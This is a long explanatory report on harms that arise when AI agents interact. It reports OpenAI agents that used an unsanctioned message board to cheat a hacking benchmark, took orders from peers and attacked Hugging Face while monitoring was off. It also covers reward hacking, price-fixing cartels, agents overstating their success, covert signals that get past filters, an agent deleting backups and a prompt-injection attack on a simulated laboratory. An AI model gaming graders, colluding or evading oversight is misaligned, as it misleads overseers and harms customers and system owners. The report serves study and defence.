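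An agent that cares only about its own score should usually leave such experiments to others. Suppose an experiment raises the chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points for each of 700 agents, but lowers the volunteer's chance by 5 points. The group can expect 0.7 more passes from the experiment (700 × 0.001) and 0.05 fewer from the volunteer's lower chance, but the volunteer is 4.9 points worse off. Economists call this a public goods problem and would expect many agents to enjoy the benefits without contributing, but METR noticed no such free-riding.

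It's less clear that the volunteers sacrificed much. Many had seen an answer they believed would disqualify them, and others had tasks they considered impossible. An agent that thinks it has no chance of passing loses nothing by helping. One agent hesitated because it had a lot of working time left, then concluded that the value of continuing was "maybe already near zero" and agreed. The agent that had invented one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own version minutes before finishing because it didn't want to endanger a task it expected to pass.

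A better test of altruism would give the same choice to agents with solvable tasks and vary how much they stand to lose. If they volunteer only when they have almost no chance of passing, they are helping because they have little to lose. If they still volunteer at a 50% chance of passing, they either value the group's success for some other reason or treat a peer's request as an order.

### Four explanations

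Researchers have suggested four explanations: strong reward-seeking, impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and the agents' training as subagents. Each predicts a different result if OpenAI were to change one thing and rerun the test.

| Explanation | Change to make | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Training as subagents | Use a version of the model without that training | Agents read the board but rarely take orders from it |
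| Reward-seeking | Give full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible | Agents with impossible tasks report them and stop |
| Impossible tasks | Remove them from the test | Far fewer agents look for a way to cheat |
| Reduced safeguards | Switch the usual safeguards back on | Agents still try to cooperate but get less far |

According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that a major reason the agents deferred to one another is that models were trained to work as subagents, which are agents directed by another agent. That would explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers and why one wrote, "We should obey collective." But only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample gave an assignment as a reason for joining, so obedience can't be the main motive for most of them. It might still explain why they trusted the board.

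Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has cooperated without permission. Anderson notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that copies of the model had coordinated with other agents across separate test runs. He thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, which would fit the explanation, but this needs confirmation. He would find it more worrying if agents had learned to cooperate simply because it helps them succeed at difficult tasks.

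Models may learn to seek reward because developers train them on tasks that a program can check. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains that the program checks only the final answer, so training reinforces a successful cheat as strongly as honest work. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times, solves it honestly 30 times and gets away with cheating five times. All 35 successful attempts earn the same reward. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, training reinforces only the five cheats. Broken tasks like this could therefore teach a model to cheat whenever it gets stuck.

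*What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, says OpenAI's own report found that training had inadvertently rewarded the models both for cheating and for talking to one another. If that is right, the same process could have produced both habits, so subagent training and reward-seeking aren't really competing explanations.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to break in. METR found that agents usually began looking for ways to cheat after receiving one of these tasks. Impossible tasks explain the timing well, but they don't fully explain the cheating, because an agent can also say that a task is impossible and stop. OpenAI's agents had also been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, before this test.

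OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the system that stored the messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. This quick return suggests that the behaviour was probably not a chance discovery by one unusual agent.

Reduced safeguards are a better explanation of how far the agents got than of why they tried, since missing filters don't make an agent want to fool a grader or follow a stranger's orders. Anderson reports that OpenAI had turned off monitoring for these evaluations and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without its usual filters for dangerous cyber activity, which METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the attackers' actions. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

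The four explanations fit together reasonably well. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for another way to pass, and reward-seeking made cheating more attractive than giving up. Their training as subagents made them ready to work for one another, and there were few safeguards to stop them. Nobody has yet run experiments to measure how much each contributed.

### Why agents look for one another

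In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and that developers then train them by trial and error, which leaves them acting as if they were still seeking rewards. To predict what a capable agent will do, he advises asking what a rational goal-seeker would do in its place.

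Bengio argues that when agents have overlapping goals, seeking reward makes it rational for them to cooperate. The agents on the board had different tasks, but a general way to fool the grader would have helped them all. According to TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), he relates the cheating to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure may stop being reliable once people, or in this case models, make it their target. Larger models with more training are better at finding ways to reach their goals, so he expects such behaviour to become more severe unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

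Bengio's argument explains why agents would read the board and use what they found there. It explains less well why they shared so much, because a rational reward-seeker would often do better by taking its peers' discoveries and contributing nothing. Sharing could be rational if agents expected something in return, and METR did find a few explicit trades, but these were a very small part of the traffic. Training to cooperate seems a more likely reason for the rest of the sharing.

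Anderson gives another explanation for why agents seek each other out, loosely based on an argument by Hu and Mallen in a post for Redwood Research. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill or access than it has, so it is more likely to fail alone and look for help. The groups that form therefore tend to contain the agents with the most ambitious goals. The OpenAI agents fit the first part of this argument, since most sought out peers after getting stuck.

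But they give little support to the conclusion. These agents got stuck because their tasks were faulty, and their goal throughout was to pass a test. Anderson calls the evidence mixed, but expects the link between getting stuck and being ambitious to grow stronger as agents become able to finish ordinary tasks alone. That depends on developers removing broken tasks, because even a very capable agent will get stuck on a modest goal that nobody can achieve.

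## Why catalogues of vulnerabilities miss these harms

If the agents that attacked Hugging Face got in through a flaw in a named piece of software, a security team could list that flaw in a public catalogue, and other users of the software could look it up and patch their own copies. But the catalogue has no natural place for the 70,000 messages, the assignments that one agent sent to others, or the agents that joined because their peers had.

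### What each catalogue records

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list of flaws in named products. MITRE, a US non-profit, manages the list, and software companies and security organisations add entries. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) mentions two entries for AI products. One concerns Auto-GPT, an early agent program that could overwrite files outside its assigned folder. The other, EchoLeak, let an attacker extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email, without any action by the user. Anyone who runs Auto-GPT can look up its entry, check whether their version is affected and install the fix.

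CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), which MITRE also manages, lists types of mistake. The Auto-GPT flaw is an example of path traversal, in which a program accepts a file name that leads outside the permitted folder. Programmers and the makers of code-scanning tools use the list to find the same mistake in other programs.

MITRE's third catalogue, ATLAS, describes what attackers do to AI systems. Nguyen and colleagues count 14 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, such as scouting a target or stealing its data. ATLAS lists specific techniques under each tactic, along with real cases and countermeasures. The spring 2025 release added 19 techniques, including impersonation. Defenders use ATLAS to work out how someone might attack their system and whether they would notice the attack.

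The US standards agency NIST publishes AI 100-2, a shared vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition covers evasion (altering an input so that a model misreads it), poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and attacks on privacy. For generative AI, it adds attacks through suppliers, hostile prompts, and instructions hidden in material the model reads.

OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes lists of security risks for application developers. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) counts ten categories in OWASP's 2025 list for language models and 15 in its first list of threats to agents. OWASP has since published a top ten for agentic applications and a guide to modelling threats in multi-agent systems.

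### Five assumptions behind an entry

The Auto-GPT flaw shows what a typical entry assumes:

- A component is faulty. One command failed to check file names.
- There is an attacker, who supplies a bad file name.
- The attack crosses a boundary, in this case the edge of the permitted folder.
- The trigger is repeatable. The same file name works every time.
- There is a fix. The developers can add the missing check.

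Some catalogues don't require all five. A CWE entry can describe a mistake that nobody has attacked, and a technique in ATLAS may misuse a feature that works as designed. But each catalogue exists to help someone remove a flaw or stop an attacker. CVE's rules normally give two problems separate numbers if the supplier could fix one without fixing the other.

Research on agents mostly makes the same assumptions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers and defines threats as vulnerabilities in agentic systems that attackers can exploit. It finds that messages between agents are among the least tested routes of attack, and that most of the field still studies single agents.

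A catalogue entry can be about groups of agents and still assume an attacker. *Multi-agent collaboration compromise* comes from a threat catalogue by FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software and standards for the financial industry. It describes "malicious or compromised agents" that put harmful data into messages, contaminate shared resources, impersonate agents with higher privileges or set off failures in the agents that depend on them. The matching countermeasure isolates agents and divides up their communication so that one agent's compromise or failure can't spread.

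Isolation makes sense against a hostile agent, and it would also slow the spread of a mistake. It does much less against the other forms of interaction harm. Anthropic's pricing agents matched prices even without a private channel. The professor's agent in the study by Chugh and colleagues failed because it couldn't see its other conversations, so isolation can also cause harm.

### Filing one case of each form

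The easiest way to see where the catalogues fall short is to try to file some cases from earlier sections.

In the scheduling experiment by Smith and colleagues, an agent usually got the meeting time it wanted by deceiving another agent. The nearest catalogue entries are impersonation in ATLAS and, in OWASP's top ten, insecure communication between agents, an entry that covers forged messages. But this agent used its own name and a channel it was allowed to use. OWASP recommends digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but a signed lie would pass that check. It's also hard to name a faulty component, even if one could call the lying agent an attacker, because an agent that arranges meetings has to believe some things it can't verify.

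The case of DeepMind's mathematical agents is easier to catalogue, at least in part, because the proof checker had a repeatable flaw that the developers could fix. But an entry for that flaw would leave out how the trick spread between agents, through a shared library that was working as designed. Even after the flaw was fixed, another trick could spread the same way.

**Bad bargains.** In Anthropic's Project Deal, a stronger agent sold a broken bike for $27 more than a weaker agent got for it from the same buyer. None of the five assumptions clearly holds here. Nobody attacked the seller, no software malfunctioned and no agent exceeded its authority. It is also unclear what would count as a fix, because giving the seller the stronger agent makes the buyer pay $27 more. A catalogue of flaws works because all honest users want the flaws gone, but here an honest buyer gains when the seller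 has the weaker agent.

In Vending-Bench Arena, three agents colluded by agreeing on a minimum price. Security specialists traditionally protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the agreement damaged none of these for the vending machines' owners. Customers would bear the loss, but they have no agent and no access to the system. The owners profit while the agreement lasts, so they have little reason to report it to the company that made the agent. Blocking the agents' messages would have stopped this agreement, but not tacit collusion, in which agents keep prices high without communicating.

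**Joint evasion of rules.** The café chain's purchasing agents split the purchase of an espresso bar into three orders, each below the approval limit. CWE has a category for business logic errors, which might cover a limit that ignores related orders. The limit wouldn't get a CVE number, because it's one firm's own setting and not a flaw in a product that others use. A scanner would also have trouble detecting the split, since three unrelated orders of the same size would look identical.

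| Case | Faulty component | Attacker | Crossed boundary | Repeatable trigger | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about a meeting | No | The lying agent, arguably | No | Only on average | No |
| Spread of false proofs | The checker, but not the library | No | Yes, the ban on cheating | For the flaw, not for its spread | For the flaw, not for its spread |
| Cheap bike | No | No | No | Only on average | Only at the buyer's expense |
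| Price floor | No | No | A legal one, possibly | Only on average | In part |
| Split purchase | The spending limit, arguably | No | The rule's purpose, but not its wording | No | In part |

The assumptions that there is an attacker and a faulty component fail most often, but the assumption that there is a reliable trigger may cause more trouble in practice. In Andon Labs' business simulations, Claude Opus 4.8 formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs. If that is the true rate, a developer who receives a report of a cartel and repeats the run three times has about a 30% chance ((2/3)<sup>3</sup>) of seeing none, and might then close the report as impossible to reproduce.

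A catalogue of products also has no obvious place for a harm that arises from a combination of agents, like the pairs in Franco and Gershenson's proof. An entry under either agent's name would be wrong about how it behaves with most partners. Listing each combination separately would soon be unmanageable, since twenty products can form 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, even before counting different versions or instructions.

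### Seventeen classes that OWASP's guide lacked

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares 17 classes of threat with OWASP's guide for multi-agent systems. The guide partly covered seven of them and did not cover the other ten.

The 17 classes include both interaction harms and other problems. Ten are clearly interaction harms by the counterfactual test, because they depend on what one agent does to another. The table matches each of these with the closest of the five forms.

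| Class | Example | Closest form | In OWASP's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective prompt framing | Confident wording gets faulty work past a checker | Manipulation | No |
| Delegation pressure exploits | A planner forces a task through over a checker's objections | Manipulation | No |
| Trust misuse between legitimate agents | An agent overstates its success so that nobody undoes its work | Manipulation | Partly |
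| Emergent insider threats | Agents with conflicting goals attack a checker's safeguards | Manipulation | Partly |
| Hallucinated inference | A checker trusts an agent and accepts a function it made up | Copying | Partly |
| Goal drift in delegated chains | A task changes as agents pass it along | Copying | Partly |
| Emergent collusion | A checker approves everything to keep success rates high | Collusion | Partly |
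| Multi-agent backdoors | Copies of a tampered model coordinate in secret | Collusion | Partly |
| Emergent covert coordination | Two agents develop a private signal that gets past a filter | Joint evasion | No |
| Heterogeneous multi-agent exploits | An attacker splits a forbidden job among agents that each obey their own rules | Joint evasion | No |

Five of the remaining classes are ordinary errors or attacks. A lone agent can learn to get high marks from a scoring program without doing the task, and a badly designed test can reward it for doing so. A checker that inherits permissions it shouldn't have is the kind of configuration mistake that security catalogues handle well. A filter that strips important details from a message can mislead a single agent too. The fifth class, the use of AI to deceive or blackmail open-source maintainers, targets humans.

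Two classes of vulnerability could count as either multi-agent or single-agent failures. In "reasoning collapse", a planner gives another agent goals too vague to carry out, but a lone agent can also write itself a vague plan. In "context confusion", an agent mixes up messages from several peers, but it might also mix up emails from several people. Measuring how much the interaction adds would require a comparison with an agent working alone.

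Only four of the ten missing classes are clear interaction harms, compared with six of the seven partly covered classes. So the guide's main gap was incomplete coverage of dealings between agents, not a failure to consider them. It often covered a problem when it came from an attacker or an isolated fault, but not when it arose between agents that were working normally. For example, it covered deception by compromised or impostor agents but not by an agent that slightly distorts the truth while doing its assigned job, and it covered deliberate tampering with an agent's purpose but not gradual changes to that purpose as agents pass a task along.

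None of the classes in the list covers bad bargains. This is unsurprising, since all but one of the examples concern agents working in the same system, where nobody negotiates a price.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt were proposing additions to the guide, so they had no reason to list threats it already covered fully. Their comparison therefore can't show how complete the guide was. It also dates from August 2025, before OWASP published its top ten for agentic applications.

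### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues attempted a broader measurement by scoring 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, grouped into nine categories. A framework scored 1 for a threat if it offered minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific countermeasure. They counted a threat as covered if the framework scored at least 2.

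OWASP's work on agents covered the most threats, 126 of the 193 (65.3%). A toolkit from the US Department of Defense and a framework by two researchers at Amazon Web Services tied for second with 62.2%. ATLAS covered 52.8%, and NIST's risk management framework, assessed together with AI 100-2, covered 48.7%. Most of this coverage is indirect. OWASP got the top score on only 28 threats (14.5%).

The paper's abstract nevertheless states that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which can't be right by the paper's own definition of coverage. A framework that covered at most half of every category would cover at most 96 threats, half of the total. OWASP covered 126 and ATLAS 102, so each must cover a majority of at least one category.

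The published averages even show which categories these are. Let s be the share of a category that a framework covers and m its average score there. Every uncovered threat scores 1 and every covered one at most 3, so

m ≤ 1 + 2s, which gives s ≥ (m − 1) / 2.

OWASP averaged 2.16 on identity and provenance (knowing which agent did what), so it covers at least 58% of that category. ATLAS averaged 2.09 on the exploitation of trust between agents, so it covers at least 54%. By the same calculation, the best framework covers more than half of the category in six of the nine categories.

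The abstract may be a garbled version of a different finding. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of all 16 frameworks, the category averages ranged from 1.23 for unpredictable behaviour to 1.58 for corrupted memory, on a scale that starts at 1. On average, then, the frameworks offer little help, although the best of them cover a good deal. The abstract's claim could be true if "coverage" meant only direct and specific countermeasures, but the paper doesn't define it that way.

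The list of threats is less reliable than its precise percentages imply. A generative AI model produced about 1,700 candidates from a long technical description of agent systems, and one certified professional carried out the first review. The prompts also required the model to explain why each threat differed from the risks of a single AI system, and a model told to do that will usually come up with a difference even when there isn't much of one. Many of the results are familiar infrastructure problems, such as stolen credentials or weakened encryption, that merely affect more agents at once. The total also depends on how finely the list divides each category. Data leakage, for example, has 34 items, while injection has only seven.

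More importantly, the list usually attributes harms to an attacker, even when they don't need one. One item describes agents that learn to behave badly together, but only because attackers corrupted their training. Another describes attackers who spread requests across many agents so that each stays under its own limit while the total goes over. The same pattern occurred at the espresso bar, where no agent needed to have bad intentions. A framework could cover all 193 threats and still be no help with a cartel or a bad bargain.

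### Lists that now name some of these harms

OWASP's top ten for agentic applications, published in late 2025, has three entries that come closer to covering these harms. Nguyen and colleagues describe each with an example.

| Entry | Example | What it fits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure communication between agents | Rogue agents exploit trust over a long conversation | Some manipulation | Lies by an agent in good standing |
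| Cascading failures | A compromised agent corrupts the agents that rely on it | Copying | Identical choices without contact |
| Rogue agents | An agent deletes backups to reduce costs | Harm without an outside attacker | Harm without a rogue agent |

The entry on cascading failures is the most useful of the three. Its example involves a compromised agent, but one of its countermeasures is a circuit breaker, which cuts off communication when something goes wrong. A circuit breaker can work whether the failure began with an attack or a mistake, so the spread of false proofs would fit this entry fairly well.

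The entry on rogue agents usefully drops the assumption of an attacker, but it still places the fault in a particular agent. The vending agents that fixed prices were trying to earn money, as instructed, and from their owners' point of view they hadn't gone rogue. No agent had to go rogue in the espresso bar case either.

A more recent taxonomy, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), goes further. It reviews 66 studies and sorts the threats into 32 families, including collusion, the spread of threats from agent to agent, and the manipulation of group decisions. It also covers how separate actions, each of them permitted, can add up to something unauthorised, as in the espresso bar case.

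Their system also makes threats easier to classify, because a threat can have several labels of each kind instead of having to fit into one category. The labels record which parts of an AI system the threat affects, where it enters or spreads, which security properties it violates, and in which kinds of system researchers have tested it. Collusion, for example, affects both the agents' reasoning and the oversight of the system, and enters through contact between agents.

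But the taxonomy is still about security. Baek and colleagues include misalignment only if someone induced it, planted it, or could exploit it as a security failure. None of their eight security properties, which range from confidentiality to physical safety, concerns whether a principal got a fair deal or a customer paid a competitive price. The collusion family mainly covers agents that create a false consensus or hide from their overseers, so it fits the case of two reviewers approving each other's code better than that of three sellers overcharging the public.

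A catalogue may also name threats that no one has tested. Of the 22 experimental studies that Baek and colleagues examined closely, 16 tested single agents and six tested groups. Their sample included only studies that had released code, data or other materials, so the balance across the whole field could be different.

### New entries or a record of incidents

The argument for adding more entries is mainly practical. Companies already build their checks around these lists, and a numbered entry can point to a countermeasure. Shared entry numbers also make tests easier to compare. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* reports, for instance, that its test attacks cover 11 of the 25 categories in two OWASP lists and parts of three more, so a buyer can quickly see what the tests leave out.

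Adding entries to a catalogue can also make threats harder to classify. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to a common standard for connecting agents to tools, gives the example of a tool that changes its behaviour after users have come to trust it. That threat falls under several of OWASP's agentic categories but matches none exactly, which makes it harder to act on. Cases without a clear culprit would probably be even harder to classify than this conventional attack, which has one.

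Some catalogues would also become less useful if they included these harms. Administrators read CVE entries to find out which products to patch. An entry for a price cartel would give them no patch to install, and thousands of such entries would make the useful ones harder to find. OWASP's lists and ATLAS, however, already describe patterns of behaviour, so they could add most forms of interaction harm by describing the exchanges between agents without specifying whether anyone intended the result.

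A record of incidents starts from the harm, so it can include cases with no flaw or attacker. In 2002, for example, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. An air traffic controller had told one crew to descend, moments before their collision-avoidance system told them to climb. The other aircraft's system told its crew to descend. The first crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The two systems had given compatible instructions, and the central problem was the conflict between the first system's advice and the controller's. A list of defective parts would have missed that conflict, but the investigators could describe it and recommend clearer rules about which instruction pilots should follow.

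An incident record for agents would need details that a vulnerability entry lacks. DeepMind's study, as the press described it, would supply most of them.

| What to record | DeepMind's mathematical agents |
|---|---|
| Agents and models | 100 agents, all on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| What passed between them | Accepted proofs in a shared library, private messages, posts on a board |
| Harm | False proofs for 34 of 71 problems |
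| Speed | About 27 minutes |
| Solo baseline | Unknown |
| Faulty component, if any | The proof checker |

The solo baseline row is the most important to keep, even when it's empty. The last row could link to a normal vulnerability entry, so that whoever maintains the checker would fix it while others studied the spread.

Incident records usually leave out the cases that went well. Without them, the records can't show how often harm occurs, and adding more reports of harm wouldn't fix this. Twenty reported cartels would mean a rate of 2% if agents had run 1,000 markets and 50% if they had run 40. Experiments with a fixed number of runs don't have this problem, which is one reason to keep them alongside the reports.

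People also have to notice a harm before they can report it. Project Deal's users didn't notice that weaker agents got them worse deals, and customers at a vending machine can't see that three sellers have agreed on a price. A record that relied on complaints would mostly contain dramatic failures, such as break-ins and lockouts, and few bad bargains or cases of collusion. To find those, someone with access to many transactions, such as a marketplace operator, would have to compare prices and outcomes across agents.

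## Rules, incentives and responsibility that reduce the harms

A designer can reduce interaction harm through five choices, and the first comes before there is a second agent.

| Choice | Forms of harm it mainly reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use several agents | All five | Slower work, and no second agent to check the first |
| What agents can see of one another | Copying, manipulation, collusion | Failures at tasks that need shared information |
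| What earns a reward | Collusion, joint evasion of rules | Somebody has to check the work |
| Which rules bind the group | Collusion, joint evasion of rules | An operator needs access to everyone's actions |
| Who pays for a loss | Bad bargains, manipulation | Negotiation, record-keeping and some privacy |

### Whether the job needs several agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, advises organisations to avoid autonomous agents when a task doesn't require them. An insurer could have a language model read the date and amount from each claim and leave the routing to ordinary software. The model then has no other agents to deceive it or collude with it, but the software will still pass on any figure the model misreads.

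Every added agent creates new ways for harm to arise, and the benefit may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's swarms of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents that processed the same amount of text. A firm should therefore try a single agent with the same computing budget before it builds a team, although a single agent can't independently check its own payments.

A business that deploys only one agent can still end up with a multi-agent system. If a shop builds an agent to serve people and a customer sends an agent instead, the shop controls only one of the two agents.

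### What agents can see of one another

Competing agents need information about their rivals to hold a cartel together. To limit that information, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests sealed bids, delayed or averaged market data, and agent names that change over time. There is a human precedent from 2016, when the European Commission got container shipping companies to stop publishing the prices they intended to charge.

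In the cartel model described earlier, delaying news of price cuts would do little on its own to prevent collusion. Even if sellers learned of a cut only after a month, a cartel of more than 100 members could still hold if each member discounted future profit by only 10% a year. Hiding which seller made the cut should work better, because the others then can't tell whom to punish. But prices in a public shop are hard to hide, since a rival's agent can look at them as a customer would.

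Agents on the same side need to share information, and the danger is that they adopt one another's errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude Sonnet agent to find the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

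A label showing who created the file, and from what, would have exposed the mistake. Using models from different companies wasn't enough to prevent it. Forms can also help. A booking agent that receives a blank "departure airport" field has a reason to ask, while one that receives a loosely worded sentence may guess. But a form covers only what its designer thought of, and hiding too much information from an agent can ruin the task, as it did when the professor's agent couldn't see its other conversations.

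### What caution costs a team

Designers can also leave communication channels open and make agents warier of the messages they receive. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of this approach in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. After the agents had started a normal project, an attacker sent one of them instructions meant to make the team blow up the laboratory.

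The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions to every agent's prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, gave every agent a false memory of having safely handled a different attack. Each kind had a passive version, in which agents simply refuse, and an active version, in which they also warn their peers. The researchers separately measured how often agents still followed odd but harmless requests.

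| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive false memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active false memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Unlike the false memories, the instructions made agents accept far fewer harmless requests. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both kinds of instruction prevented every explosion, but agents then accepted only 17% to 26% of harmless requests, down from 92%. A passive false memory also prevented every explosion with that model, and agents still accepted 92%. So the "tax" in the title, the loss of helpfulness, depends on the defence. It is less certain which of the four defences protects best, because chance could explain the differences between them.

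Whether an agent accepts an odd request is also only a rough measure of teamwork, because an agent that questions one may be doing its job. Peigné and colleagues did not measure how much research the defended teams completed.

Later work by Basta and colleagues supports part of the result. They tested a cautionary instruction on newer models and found that it mainly changed how readily the models gave in, which fits the finding that general warnings make agents reject good and bad messages alike. They did not test false memories, so their work doesn't confirm that false memories avoid this problem. All five models in the laboratory were 2024 versions from OpenAI, and the attacks were simple.

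### What earns a reward

In the earlier example of two reviewing agents, each earned 10 points a round by approving everything and 4 if both reported faults. Suppose the firm rechecks one approval in five and deducts 40 points for a missed fault. An agent that approves everything then loses an average of 8 points a round (40 ÷ 5), which leaves it 2, less than the 4 it would earn if both reported faults. Any deduction above 30 points would make honest reviewing the better choice. The drawback is that someone has to recheck a fifth of the work.

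A similar change can break a cartel. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee to protect the first seller that cuts its price. If the others respond with a price war, the market operator tops up that seller's income. In the cartel model, each of the three sellers earns about €33 a period at the cartel price. A seller that undercuts the others gets almost €100 at once and then nothing during the price war. If the operator guarantees it €40 a period during the war, undercutting is better however patient the seller is. All the sellers can work this out, so in theory the cartel never forms and the operator never pays.

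Sellers might stage a price war to collect the guarantee. Idowu and colleagues similarly warn that agents could take turns colluding and reporting one another for the reward.

### Public rules with fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforced rules prevent collusion better than telling agents not to collude. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products, one of them at lower cost. The agents could not talk to each other.

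The experiment follows an earlier study by Lin and colleagues. With that study's settings, the price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity. Each firm's cost per unit is 40 for its cheaper product and 50 for the other. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| What the firms do | Output of cheaper product, per firm | Output of other product, per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
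|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Take one product each | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |
| Both hold back evenly | 30 | 30 | 70 | 1,500 |

In the first row, neither firm can gain by changing only its own output. If the firms divide the market, each earns 356 more per round and buyers pay more for both products.

The study compared three conditions. In the first, agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program checked the public results each round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product, and applied a published scale of penalties. These rose from a warning, through fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, to a temporary suspension. Firms could have their penalties eased by competing again. The program never changed an agent's decision, but it told both agents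 their current standing.

Fines deter a firm that cares only about profit when

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its size and Δπ is the gain from colluding. In the example above, a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so it deters the firm if the chance of a fine is at least 56% (356 ÷ 630). A 75% fine needs only a 26% chance.

Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The collusion score ranged from 0 (no more market division than under competition) to 4 (severe).

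| Condition | Average score | Severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference overall, while enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. But the threat of penalties wasn't enough on its own, since the program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one penalty.

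The comparison has a weakness, because the program fined firms for much the same market patterns that the collusion score measures. Firms could raise prices without dividing the market. In the last row of the first table, buyers pay 70, the same as under full division, yet the collusion score would be 0. The program also checks for firms whose output stays nearly identical, which might catch this. Lower profits suggest that the agents didn't simply switch to another form of collusion, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute them partly to the fines, so the prices that buyers paid would be better evidence.

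The agents under enforced rules also received a status notice every round, so a run with notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors, and that agents may learn to stay just within fixed limits. A real market would need an operator that can see every firm's output and has the authority to fine firms.

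### Borrowing from the fight against human cartels

Idowu and colleagues propose five kinds of measure taken from human markets, including fines. They give examples but did not test the measures together.

| Measure | Human example | Version for agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | A €2.93 billion fine for truck makers in 2016 | Lower scores, fewer tools, exclusion from a market | Agents may avoid useful cooperation too |
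| Leniency for informers | MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing that cartel | No penalty for the first agent to report | False reports, and claims that are hard to check |
| Audits | Regulators search electricity bids for suspicious patterns | Random checks, and reruns with a channel removed | Huge logs, and agents that learn to look normal |
| Market design | Sealed bids and help for new competitors | Less visible rivals, newcomers, a mix of models | Less legitimate cooperation |
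| Governance | Independent observers at procurement meetings | Separate teams to build agents and to set penalties | Delay, and too many decisions for people to review |

Of the measures used against human cartels, leniency for members who confess is the hardest to apply to AI agents. A manager in a cartel usually knows it is a cartel, but an agent that has drifted into matching prices may have nothing to confess. Reports also need to reach someone with the power to act on them. DeepMind's mathematical agents complained about cheating, but no one with that power read their complaints.

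Evidence is divided on whether mixing different models reduces collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which a greater variety of agents reduced collusion. In *Institutional AI*, mixed pairs without rules averaged 3.2 and pairs of the same model 3.0, so variety gave no protection there.

Most of these measures face two obstacles. Responsibility is hard to assign, because high prices may result from how several agents respond to one another rather than from any single decision. Agents can also change identity easily. A seller whose agent is banned can alter it slightly and return under a new name. A penalty on the principal, such as the loss of a deposit, would still apply after the change, but only if the market's operator knows who the principal is.

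### One organisation or several

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts its advice by who can enforce it. When one organisation governs every agent, it can apply all the controls itself. It can narrow authority each time one agent delegates to another, check that authority again before every important action, and make sure that stopping an agent also stops the agents it started. It should test all the agents together and give each one a named owner who is accountable for it.

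When several organisations share a system, they need an agreement that covers each member's duties, how its agents may be set up, how to settle disputes and who bears a loss. They also need common infrastructure, such as message formats and a register of agents. On the open internet there may be no agreement, so the default is to distrust other agents and verify or contain each interaction.

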